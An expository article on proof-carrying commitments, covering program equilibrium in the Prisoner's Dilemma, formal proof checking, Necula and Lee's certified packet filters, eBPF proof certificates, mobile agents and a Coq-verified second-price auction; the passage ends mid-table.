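# Proof-carrying commitments: how a complex agent can certify that it will cooperate

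## The problem: trusting a program too large to read

A proof-carrying commitment is a promise about how a computer program will behave toward others, together with a machine-checkable formal proof that it will behave that way. The idea combines two lines of research. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) introduced proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety that an operating system checks before running it. Separately, game theorists asked how programs would treat each other if each could read the other's code first. Practical interest has grown with AI agents that buy, book and negotiate for people. As Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a client who hires another company's agent may be unable to inspect how it makes its choices. Access to the code might not help much, since it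 may be far too large for anyone to read.

### Two programs, one game

The simplest case has two programs, A and B, which belong to different owners and meet once. Each receives the full text of the other as its input, and each then outputs one of two moves, cooperate or defect. The owners collect these payoffs, A's owner first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
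| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, the "temptation" payoff, and the cooperator gets −1, the "sucker" payoff. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives an everyday example in which two programmers each decide whether to open some of their disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other opens theirs.

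If the programs could not read each other, each owner would submit one that defects, because defecting earns 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 0 rather than −1 against a defector. Both owners would then earn 0, although each would earn 2 if both programs cooperated.

A program is text as well as instructions, so one program can read another as data, and this changes the game. Tennenholtz used this in a very short program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and credits Howard and McAfee, who described equivalent programs in the 1980s.

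Two CliqueBots form what Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs such that neither owner could earn more by submitting a different program while the other owner's stays the same. Let U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) be the payoffs to A's owner and B's owner when A is program p and B is program q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p′, q) ≤ U₁(p, q) for every program p′, and U₂(p, q′) ≤ U₂(p, q) for every program q′.

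Two CliqueBots pass this test. Their texts match, so both cooperate and each owner gets 2. If one owner submits a different text, the remaining CliqueBot defects. The deviating owner gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, Barasz and colleagues' term for a program that never cooperates while its opponent defects.

Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Tennenholtz proved that programs of the CliqueBot type can sustain, in equilibrium, any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each gets at least what the other could hold them down to, which is 0 here. The agreements that readable code makes possible can therefore be unfair. For instance, both players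 could submit the same program, which makes player 2 always cooperate and player 1 cooperate half the time, and which defects if the other program's text differs. Player 1 then gets 2.5 on average and player 2 gets 0.5, and neither gains by submitting a different program.

### Why an exact copy is too much to ask

CliqueBot compares texts, although its owner cares about behavior. Suppose B's owner adds a comment to the file, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. The two programs still have the same logic, but their texts now differ, so both defect and each owner's payoff falls from 2 to 0. Critch (2016) gives this example in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and adds that versions written in the programming languages C++ and Python would also defect on each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based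 Program Equilibria*, imagine that another community of programmers writes a slightly different CliqueBot, and the two versions again defect on each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, relate a general objection from the economists Peters and Szentes that such programs cooperate only with the exact programs of the equilibrium, so they cannot handle anything new.

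A list of approved program texts would help a little. Barasz and colleagues considered one and called the resulting cooperation brittle, because someone outside the program still has to work out which texts belong on the list. Every software update would also require a new entry.

It would be better if A could establish from B's code what B will do. A one-line program that always cooperates is easy to verify, but it cannot negotiate a supply contract. A program capable of doing so is hard to verify. Cooper and colleagues warn that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

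Without a proof, a capable reader can often predict whether a program will cooperate, but will sometimes be wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They then ran the code to check the predictions. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

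Against opponents from a fixed library, a score of 88% seems good enough to act on, and newer models would probably score higher. If a reader cooperates whenever it predicts cooperation, and 88 in 100 of those predictions hold, its owner averages 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 1 = 1.64 per game. But an opposing owner who wants the payoff of 3 can test programs in private until the reader wrongly predicts that one will cooperate, and then submit that one. It is unclear how often this would happen. In the repeated games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran, agents instructed to deceive did not score substantially better than their opponents. Still, a good record of prediction gives no assurance about a program that somebody picked because it defeats the predictor.

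### Checking a proof, line by line

A certificate is meant to remove the conflict between capability and verifiability. The owner of the capable program supplies a proof about it, and the other side only has to check that proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues for this approach in the extreme case of an AI system far more capable than the people who must control it, because even such a system cannot do what is provably impossible. That is true, but the guarantee depends on exactly what the proof establishes, so the terms need careful definition.

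The *specification* is the exact statement to be proved. A *formal proof* is a finite list of lines in a fixed symbolic language. Each line either is an axiom, a statement everyone accepts in advance, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The *checker* is the program that goes through the lines and accepts or rejects the proof.

Suppose B's code contains a foolish but short rule: cooperate with any opponent whose text has fewer than 1,000 characters. A's text has 412. The specification is "B cooperates with A", and the certificate has three lines:

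1. If A's text has fewer than 1,000 characters, then B cooperates with A.
2. A's text has fewer than 1,000 characters.
3. B cooperates with A.

The checker finds line 1 among the statements it accepts as starting points, which here include a translation of B's code into logic. It confirms line 2 by counting. Line 3 relies on a rule called *modus ponens*, which infers Y from "if X then Y" and X. So the checker confirms that line 2 matches the "if" part of line 1, symbol for symbol, and that line 3 matches the "then" part. Finally, it compares line 3 with the specification. They match, so it accepts the proof. If line 3 had read "B cooperates with everyone", the comparison would have failed.

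None of these steps calls for any insight into B. If B's code ran to a million lines, getting from the code to line 1 might take a very long proof, but each step would be just as mechanical. (The number of lines is a poor measure of length for this purpose. Critch counts characters, because a three-line proof could have a first line too long for any physical computer to store.)

The checker confirms only that the lines follow the rules. The truth of the conclusion depends on *soundness*, which means that everything the proof system proves is true. If the translation of B's code were wrong, the three lines above would still pass, and B might defect. Duclaux and colleagues, like most people who work on these games, assume soundness from the start.

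Finding a proof can take far more computation than checking one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives code for both tasks. The checker takes one candidate proof and returns yes or no. The proof search runs the checker on every string of characters, in alphabetical order, until one passes or the length limit is reached. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, so the search could need that many runs of the checker, while a supplied proof needs one. Practical provers search far more cleverly, but certificates are attractive because checking a proof is easier than searching for one. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) groups proof-carrying code with the classic computing problems whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check.

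The checker can be small enough to verify. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for the Linux kernel, with machine-checked proofs that the checker is sound and that its running time and memory use have linear bounds.

### Why the recipient cannot just analyze the program

No general analyzer can correctly determine, for every program and opponent, whether the program will cooperate. If one existed, the recipient could run it on any program it received and would not need a certificate. To see why none can exist, suppose V is such an analyzer, which takes the text of a program and its opponent. Someone could then write a program, Contrary, that runs V on its own text and its opponent's, then defects if V answers "cooperates" and cooperates if V answers "defects". V's answer would be wrong in either case, so V cannot exist.

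Alan Turing used an argument of this kind to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to a hypothetical verifier of AI systems in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

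The theorem is weaker for real computers because they are finite. Melo and colleagues grant that if a neural network's input has a fixed length, one could in principle try every input. There are 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits, so 1,000 bits, a sentence or two of text, would require about 10³⁰¹ trials.

A checker of supplied proofs avoids the problem because it only has to decide whether a given text is a valid proof of a given statement. The text is finite, so the checker always finishes. Contrary's owner can submit anything, but if the proof system is sound, no certificate for "Contrary cooperates" will pass unless Contrary does cooperate.

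The drawback is that the recipient learns little from a rejection. The program may be treacherous, or it may be well behaved but have an owner who failed to find the proof. For some well-behaved programs, a given proof system contains no proof to find. A cautious recipient has to treat all of these cases alike, so owners have a reason to design programs with the proof in mind. Melo and colleagues likewise recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

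### A promise with a proof attached

In a proof-carrying commitment, a *producer* supplies a program, or a single action that the program requests, with a certificate that the program or action meets a specification about behavior toward others. A *recipient* runs a checker on the certificate and relies on the result. In the game above, B's owner could supply a proof that B cooperates with A, and A could cooperate because of it, whatever language B was written in. The programs FairBot and DupocBot search for such a proof themselves. Ciliberto and colleagues attach a proof to each action of an AI agent, so nobody has to prove anything about the model inside the agent.

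An important practical question for any scheme of this kind is who does the work of finding the proof. Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of automating that work one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. AI now does part of it. The developers of *Keel* used Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to help write their proofs in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, and they relied on Lean rather than the AI tools for correctness. A mistake by the AI could waste their time, but it would not make Lean accept a faulty proof.

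Among the properties a producer might certify, a spending limit is easy to state exactly, but whether a hotel suits a family is not. For cases like the hotel, Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. A proof can then establish that the agent booked a hotel the expert rated highly enough, but not that the family will like it.

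A recipient could accept a false certificate because of an error in the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to be true. It includes the soundness of the proof system, the checker's code, and the match between the program in the proof and the program that actually runs. Crude tampering should fail, since in Necula and Lee's system altered code is accepted only if it still satisfies the recipient's policy. But even if the whole trusted base is correct, the specification may not express what the parties meant, and the checker will then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

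## Packet filters that prove their safety to an operating system

The kernel of an operating system has full access to the computer's memory, so its designers are reluctant to let other people's code run inside it. Network monitoring gives them a reason to allow it. Every packet arriving from the network passes through the kernel, but a monitoring program usually needs only a few of them. So the program installs a *packet filter*, a short routine that the kernel runs on each packet to decide whether to pass it on. A faulty or malicious filter could overwrite any data in the kernel.

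In 1996 the standard protection was the BSD Packet Filter, or BPF. Users wrote filters in a restricted language, and an interpreter in the kernel checked each memory access as the filter ran on every packet. Necula and Lee replaced these checks with a single check at installation. In their system the filter's author is the producer and the kernel is the recipient. The certificate backs a promise that the filter will not interfere with the rest of the machine, which is a modest promise about behavior toward others.

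### The published policy

The kernel's designers first publish a safety policy. It contains a procedure that takes any piece of machine code and computes the condition that the code's producer must prove. It also contains the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use, and a *precondition*, which states what the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the filter. The designers can add a *postcondition*, which must be true when the filter finishes.

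For packet filters, Necula and Lee adopted BPF's notion of safety. A filter may read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It may jump forward in its own code but never back, and it must not change the processor registers that the kernel relies on. (A register is a storage cell inside the processor. On the DEC Alpha, the machine in the experiment, each one holds 64 bits, or 8 bytes.)

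When the kernel calls the filter, register r1 holds the packet's address and r2 its length in bytes, which is at least 64, the minimum for an Ethernet packet. The Alpha loads 8 bytes at a time, from addresses divisible by 8. If rd(a) means "it is safe to read the 8 bytes at address a", the central part of the precondition is, for every i:

> if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + i)

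A similar clause uses wr(a), for safe writing, to describe the scratch area.

Necula and Lee defined safety using an imaginary Alpha that halts whenever a program tries to read an address without rd or write to one without wr. A program is safe if it never triggers such a halt. The real Alpha doesn't check these accesses, but a program proven to pass every check behaves identically on both machines.

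### Computing the condition for one byte

Suppose a filter needs byte 14 of the packet, part of which gives the length of the header in an internet (IP) packet. Since 14 is not a multiple of 8, the filter loads bytes 8 to 15 together and then isolates the right one:

1. `LDQ r0, 8(r1)` loads the 8 bytes at address r1 + 8 into r0.
2. `SRL r0, 48, r0` shifts r0 right by 48 bits, which drops bytes 8 to 13.
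3. `AND r0, 255, r0` keeps only the lowest 8 bits, which are byte 14.
4. `RET` returns to the kernel.

The procedure in the policy works backward from the last instruction to the first. For each one, it records what must be true just before that instruction runs for everything from there on to be safe.

| Instruction | Condition just before it |
| --- | --- |
| Return | The postcondition |
| Arithmetic | The condition after it, with the newly computed value substituted for the register |
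| Load from address a | rd(a), and the condition after it, with the loaded value substituted |
| Store to address a | wr(a), and the condition after it, with the memory updated |
| Jump if a register is 0 | If the register is 0, the condition at the target; otherwise, the condition at the next instruction |

The filter policy has no real postcondition, so the condition before instruction 4 is simply "true". Instructions 3 and 2 change r0, but "true" does not mention r0, so substitution leaves it as it is. Instruction 1 is a load, and it adds rd(r1 + 8). The producer must therefore prove that for all contents of the registers and memory, the precondition implies rd(r1 + 8). The proof is short:

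1. If 0 ≤ 8 < r2 and 8 is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + 8). (This is the precondition with i = 8.)
2. 8 < r2, because the precondition says that r2 is at least 64.
3. 8 is a multiple of 8 and is not negative.
4. rd(r1 + 8), by modus ponens.

If the filter had tried to load from offset 14 directly, the condition would have been rd(r1 + 14), which the precondition does not guarantee. A load from offset 64 would also fail, because the packet may be only 64 bytes long.

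That second failure matters in practice. To find the destination port in a TCP packet, a filter reads the header length from byte 14, multiplies it by 4 and adds 16. The header length can be up to 15, so the offset can reach 76, which is beyond the end of a short packet. The filter has to compare the offset with r2 and jump if the packet is too short. The jump rule then weakens the condition on the load to "if the offset lies within the packet, the address is readable", which the producer can prove.

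So a certified filter may still contain a check of this kind. The paper's title includes the phrase "without run-time checking", but according to the text this refers only to checks added to the filter's own algorithm. A producer who cannot prove that an access is safe can even add a check before it, which makes the proof easier but the program slower. Necula and Lee did not need to do this in any of their examples.

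### The four filters

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in Alpha assembly language. Their theorem prover, which they admitted was a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof without the programmer's help. Sometimes it got stuck, and the programmer had to supply a fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. The prover kept these facts for later sessions, and eventually it handled most practical filters on its own.

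The kernel's validator extracts the code from the delivered file and computes the condition itself, so a producer cannot substitute an easier one. It then checks that the attached proof establishes that condition. The proofs are written in a notation called the Edinburgh Logical Framework, in which checking a proof means checking types, much as a compiler confirms that a program never adds a number to a name. The type checker took about five pages of C code.

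| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for checking (KB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP (address lookup) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The code's producer had to find each proof, which took thousands of times longer than checking it.

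To measure speed, Necula and Lee replayed 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University on a 175 MHz Alpha. BPF's interpreted filters were about 10 times slower than the certified ones. Filters in Modula-3, a programming language that guarantees memory safety, were also slower, partly because its type system could not express that every packet has at least 64 bytes. The compiler therefore left in checks that the certified filters' proofs made unnecessary.

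These comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of proof-carrying code, because the certified filters were also hand-tuned. The fairest comparison is probably with software fault isolation, which inserts checks around a program's memory operations. The researchers added these checks to the same hand-written filters, and the certified versions ran about 25% faster than the checked ones. That is a much smaller gain than a factor of 10, but still worthwhile for code that runs on every packet.

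Checking the proof takes time at the start, which the filter must make up by processing packets faster than the alternatives. The TCP filter did so after 1,200 packets against BPF, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so this took roughly 1 second, 10 seconds and half a minute. For a filter that runs all day, the checking time is negligible. A program that runs once and handles a single request would not make up the time, and its recipient would need some other reason to want a proof, such as a property that no run-time check can enforce.

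### Altered code, and safe code that does nothing useful

An attacker could alter the code or the proof before it reaches the kernel. If the attacker changes the load offset in the four-instruction fragment above from 8 to 16, the kernel computes the condition rd(r1 + 16), but the attached proof ends in rd(r1 + 8). The kernel therefore rejects the file, even though the new code is safe. If the attacker attached a valid proof for the new code, the kernel would accept the file without harm to itself.

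Suppose instead that the attacker leaves the load alone and changes the mask in instruction 3 from 255 to 15. The condition is still rd(r1 + 8), so the old proof fits, and the kernel installs a filter that doesn't compute what its author intended. The filter may discard exactly the packets the author was looking for.

Necula and Lee call their files tamper-proof, and for the kernel's purposes they are right, because if the policy and checker are correct, an alteration is either detected or leaves the code within the policy. This does not protect the filter's owner, since a change that stays within the policy can go undetected. A digital signature would have exposed both alterations, because it covers every bit of the file. But a signature only shows where code came from, and an unsafe program can be signed as easily as a safe one, so a party that cares about both origin and behavior needs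 a signature and a proof.

The policy also doesn't require the filter to be useful. A filter consisting of the single instruction `RET` has the condition "true" and a trivial proof, but it never reads a packet. The kernel can ignore this because a useless filter hurts only the person who installed it. In an agreement between two parties, the recipient relies on the result, so the postcondition, which was empty in this experiment, would have to specify most of what was promised.

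The same framework allows richer policies. For example, Necula and Lee imagined a kernel table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. User code could read its own entry but could change the data word only if the tag was not zero. They certified a seven-instruction program under this policy, and the proof took 1.4 milliseconds to check. They also suggested policies that require a program to acquire a lock before writing to shared data and release it before finishing. Such policies are closer to a commitment toward others, but Necula and Lee had not yet tried them. The imaginary Alpha has no caches, interrupts or timing, so the model cannot cover these. But the ban on backward jumps ensures that a packet filter finishes.

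### Loops, and compilers that write proofs

Most useful programs contain loops, which make proofs much harder to find. The procedure for computing the condition works backward from the end of the program, but the last instruction in a loop leads back to the first. The standard remedy is a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every round, such as "the position so far is a multiple of 8 and lies within the packet". The producer proves that the invariant is true on entry and that each round preserves it. The invariant then serves as the precondition for the code inside the loop.

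Necula and Lee tried this on a routine that computes the checksum of an IP header, which has 39 instructions, 8 of them in the main loop. The certified routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write the invariants by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to automating proofs for general assembly programs. They also worried about the size of proofs, which can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially if it has long runs of conditional jumps. Extra invariants help limit this growth by dividing the program into pieces with separate, smaller proofs.

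A *certifying compiler* would do much of this work by producing the proof as it translates a program from a safe language into machine code. Its task is easier than that of a prover that works only from machine code, because the source language already guarantees that the program is safe and the compiler only has to show that its translation preserved the guarantee. In 1996 Necula and Lee had a toy compiler of this kind for a small language and planned to extend it.

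### Linux and the search for proofs inside the kernel

Linux today runs far more elaborate extensions than packet filters. Developers write them for eBPF, or extended BPF, and use them for networking, tracing and security. The kernel contains an analyzer, called the verifier, which tries to establish that each submitted program is safe and will terminate, without requiring a proof from the developer.

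This arrangement is convenient for developers, who submit only the program. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, points out that the kernel also doesn't have to trust any compiler or other outside tool, although this is also true of proof-carrying code. But the kernel must reconstruct, under strict limits on time and memory, facts that the compiler may have derived and discarded. When it fails, it rejects the program. Rice's theorem makes some rejections of safe programs unavoidable, but many have a more ordinary cause.

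*Keel* gives the example of a program with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes s bytes at the start of the buffer, where s can be anything from 0 to 800, and then writes at most 800 − s more, beginning at position s. The second write can never go past byte 800, since s + (800 − s) = 800. But the verifier tracks the possible range of each quantity separately. It records that the second write's starting position and length are each between 0 and 800, but not that the maximum length depends on the starting position. It therefore calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

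A more precise analysis could fix this, but it would put large, slow software into the most sensitive part of the system. Sun (2025) instead brought back a limited form of proof-carrying code, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal to the Linux developers. With BCF, the verifier works as before until it reaches a check that it cannot pass. It then goes back over the instructions that led there and records exactly what they compute. From this record it builds a formula for the case where the program reaches this point and the check fails. For the buffer, the formula amounts to "s is between 0 and 800, and s + (800 − s) is greater than 800".

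The kernel then pauses its analysis and passes the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel. That program runs cvc5, an automated solver, which looks for a proof that no values can make the formula true. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is valid, resumes its analysis. For the buffer example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

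The division of labor is thus much the same as in 1996. The kernel does not need to trust the solver. Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000. The main difference is that the kernel now requests proofs only where its own analysis is too coarse.

Sun tested the framework on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and the kernel could then accept 403 of them (79%). He had chosen the 512 from a collection of 1,588 compiled files. He told a kernel maintainer that many of the files were the same source program compiled with different settings, so he kept only those that the verifier analyzed differently. *Keel* found that 1,226 of the 1,588 files (77%) loaded. The two rates are close, so the handling of duplicates does not seem to affect the result much. Neither rate measures how often developers would benefit in everyday work, because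 the collection consists of programs that had problems.

Proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took up to about 3 seconds to check. Sun's code for the checker sets a hard limit of 8 MB on the size of a proof. Even a short program can need a long proof. One of his examples, with about ten instructions, shifts a number so that only copies of its sign bit remain, which gives 0 or −1, and then masks the result with −134, which gives 0 or −134. A later branch applies only if the result is −136, so the program can never take it. Any programmer could see this with a little thought, but cvc5's proof took 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

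According to *Keel*, though, 98.6% of certificates took only about 12 or 13 millionths of a second to check inside the kernel. The remaining 1.4% had a median size of 5.4 KB and took the original checker a median of 110 millionths of a second. These delays hardly matter to someone loading a program. The computer that loads the program also has to find the proof, so it needs a copy of the solver.

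A 2026 variant called Proof-Carrying BPF, which *Keel* also describes, moves that work to the developer. The compiler runs its own copy of the kernel's verifier, finds the places where it gets stuck, and stores the proofs in the compiled file. This is close to the certifying compiler that Necula and Lee had in mind, except that the compiler must predict the exact formulas the kernel will produce. A kernel with a somewhat different verifier might produce different formulas, which would make the stored proofs useless.

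Neither version makes the trusted base smaller. The old verifier still has to be correct, because it decides which checks are necessary and writes the formulas. The proof checker is another component that could contain errors, and *Keel* found 13 bugs in BCF's. Sun argues that the checker is much easier to maintain than the verifier, because its 50 rules are independent and a new rule cannot break an old one. As of late 2026 the framework was still a set of patches that researchers had to apply to the kernel themselves.

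Other researchers would move the search for proofs entirely out of the kernel. According to *Keel*, an earlier attempt called ExoBPF produced very large proofs, and its developers abandoned it. More recent designs try to keep the certificates small or get more help from the programmer. In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues have developers annotate their C code. A verifier checks the annotated program, a special compiler carries the annotations into the eBPF code, and a small checker examines the result. In *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, Hamza and Zavalia (2025) infer the certificates automatically from types, so that only the checker needs a secure environment. Their tool did better than Prevail, an existing eBPF verifier, on most of the industrial benchmarks they tried.

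Fink and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich are building a checker that accepts only a fixed set of reasoning steps specific to eBPF. The certificate supplies the loop invariants that Necula and Lee wrote by hand. For a loop that reads through a packet, an invariant might relate the loop counter, the current position and the end of the packet. The checker confirms that the invariant is true when the loop starts, that each iteration preserves it, and that it implies every read is safe. Unlike the current verifier, the checker does not have to explore the loop repeatedly, and early experiments suggest that this helps most with larger programs. So far the prototype handles only a subset of eBPF.

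The policy itself may be the harder problem. The 1996 policy for packet filters had a precondition of a few lines, and a filter called no other code. An eBPF program can call many kernel functions and hold resources that it must later release, and the rules for these change as Linux develops. Fink leaves the question of who would maintain a policy for eBPF, and in what form, to future research.

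## A shopping agent and an auction house that carry proofs

In 1998 Necula and Lee applied proof-carrying code to mobile agents, which are programs that travel across a network and run on strangers' computers. The agents' safety policies were broader than those for a packet filter, which stays on one machine and works for whoever installed it. Besides requiring memory safety, a policy could restrict which data an agent may access, limit the resources it uses, and protect the internal layout of the host's data.

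A shopping agent shows why a host might want all of these. Suppose a traveler sends an agent to an airline's server to find and report the lowest fare. Running the agent there avoids sending every record over the network, but the airline has to admit code from a stranger. The airline wants the agent to read only the fares open to this customer, send few messages, finish quickly and leave the records intact.

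### Turning the airline's limits into conditions

The airline can control access to data with the method that protected the kernel's memory, in which the producer proves that every read is safe. In a patent on proof-carrying code, *Safe to execute verification of software*, the host's own rules define which addresses are safe, and they could even forbid all reads.

Say each fare record starts at some address p, with an access level at p and the fare itself at p + 8, and this customer has clearance 2. The airline publishes two rules:

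> for every record p, it is safe to read p
>
> if the level stored at p is at most 2, it is safe to read p + 8

A well-behaved agent loads the level, compares it with 2, and skips the record if the level is higher. This comparison makes the condition on reading the fare "if the level stored at p is at most 2, it is safe to read p + 8". That is exactly the second rule, so the proof takes one line. An agent without the comparison would need a proof that p + 8 is safe to read whatever the level, which the rules don't allow.

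The host limits messages through the functions it offers its guests. The policy lists each function the agent may call, with a precondition the agent must establish before the call and a postcondition it may assume afterwards. If the airline allows three messages, it can keep a count, require the count to be below 3 before each call to "send", and state that each call raises the count by one. An agent that sends one message at the end only has to prove that 0 is less than 3.

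An agent might try to disguise which function it calls. On a processor like the Alpha, the program computes the address it calls, so the host may not be able to tell from the code alone which function that is. In the patent, the producer labels each call with its destination. The host doesn't trust the label, so it requires the producer to prove that the computed address equals the address of the named function. If the label is false, the producer would have to prove a false statement.

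Running time is harder to certify. Suppose the agent executes 12 instructions per record and 30 outside the loop, and the airline guarantees at most 1,000 records. The producer can prove that the total is at most 12 × 1,000 + 30 = 12,030 instructions, using a loop invariant that relates the instructions used so far to the records read so far. But the system also has to count the instructions. The generator described in Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* is hard-coded to treat only memory operations, function calls and returns as potentially unsafe. A limit on all instructions would probably require changing the generator, which is part of the trusted base.

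The usual alternative is to monitor a program and stop it when it exceeds a limit. Aspinall et al., in *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices*, object that monitoring itself uses resources, that stopping a program wastes what it has already consumed, and that somebody has to program a recovery. For example, a shopping agent stopped halfway has used the airline's processor without finding a fare. Their project instead attaches proofs of resource bounds to mobile code, mainly bounds on heap space, the memory a program requests while it runs.

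### Leaving the host's data in order

Necula works through a policy that protects the layout of data. The host keeps a list whose entries are either whole numbers or pairs of numbers. To tell them apart, it stores the number x as 2x + 1, which is always odd, so 3 is stored as 7. It stores a pair as the address where the pair begins, which is always even. If a guest overwrote the 7 with a 6, the host would treat the 6 as an address and look there for a pair.

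The policy therefore lets a guest write only an odd number, or an even number that is the address of a genuine pair, into an entry. Its postcondition requires the list to be well formed when the guest returns. The packet filters of 1996 had no real postcondition. Adding one is a step toward a commitment because the guest's producer now certifies the state in which the guest leaves a list that belongs to someone else.

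Necula's example of a guest is a short program that adds up such a list. One line of the printed program adds the running total to a number from the list and then reads memory at the resulting address. The line was presumably meant only to add. The policy allows the total to be any number, so nobody could prove the address is valid, and the host would reject the program.

Necula puts the policy for the Java programming language's type system at about 150 proof rules, and the host has to trust all of them. Foundational proof-carrying code keeps the host's verifier as small as possible, but the producer must then supply much more detailed proofs. Necula preferred a larger verifier that required less from producers, and reports that it could handle very large programs.

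Anyone may supply the proof, since the host trusts only its own checker. The patent describes several arrangements. The agent's owner can send the code and proof together, which saves a round of communication. The host can search for the proof itself if the proof is easy to find but too large to send. A powerful machine such as a firewall can also check the proof once and pass the code on to weaker machines that trust that machine. A shopping agent visits many hosts, so if twenty airlines publish different policies, its owner may need twenty proofs. A common policy would require only one.

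All of this protects the airline but gives the traveler no assurance, even though the airline's server runs the agent and can read anything in its memory, including the highest fare the traveler would pay. Recent work with AI agents also focuses on protecting the host. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a prototype in which AI agents repair a company's data pipelines, the programs that move and transform its data. The agents can work on a separate branch of the data, and correctness checks inspired by proof-carrying code protect the production version.

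### An auction house that proves how to bid

In 2013 Bai, Tadjouddine and colleagues reversed the roles in *A Proof-Carrying Code Approach to Certificate Auction Mechanisms*, making the host the producer. An auction house publishes its rules with proofs about them, written for Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. A buyer's agent downloads both, checks the proofs, and then decides whether to take part and how to bid. The auction house has to find each proof only once, however many agents visit. Without a proof, an agent could try to verify a property of the rules itself by model checking, a systematic search through the auction's possible states, but the computation can grow exponentially.

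The main example is the second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction. Every bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent's owner values a camera at $100. The owner's gain is $100 minus the price if the agent wins, and 0 if it loses. The table gives the gain from three possible bids:

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids $80 | Agent bids $100 | Agent bids $120 |
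| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $90 | 0 (loses) | 10 | 10 |
| $110 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | −10 |
| $130 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |

In every row, a bid of $100 does at least as well as the others, because the agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Raising the bid to $120 makes a difference only if the best rival bid lies between $100 and $120, and then the agent pays more than the camera is worth to its owner. Lowering it to $80 makes a difference only if the best rival bid lies between $80 and $100, and then the agent loses a camera it could have bought for less than $100. Bidding one's true value is therefore a *dominant strategy*, one that is never worse than any other, whatever the other bidders do.

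### From the table to a theorem

A table covers twelve combinations, and the theorem has to cover all of them. Let v be the owner's value, b the agent's bid and m the highest rival bid. Bai and colleagues define two functions in Coq, which amount to this:

> Truthful(v, m) = v − m if m ≤ v, and 0 otherwise
>
> Other(b, v, m) = v − m if m ≤ b, and 0 otherwise

The claim is that Truthful(v, m) is at least as large as Other(b, v, m) for all whole numbers b, v and m. The proof divides the possibilities into six cases, three for bidding too much and three for bidding too little:

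| Case | Gain from bidding b | Gain from bidding v | Example with v = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b > v and m > b | 0 | 0 | b = 120, m = 130 |
| b > v and m ≤ v | v − m | v − m | b = 120, m = 90 |
| b > v and v < m ≤ b | v − m, a loss | 0 | b = 120, m = 110 |
| b < v and m ≤ b | v − m | v − m | b = 80, m = 70 |
| b < v and m ≥ v | 0 | 0 | b = 80, m = 110 |
| b < v and b < m < v | 0 | v − m, a profit | b = 80, m = 90 |

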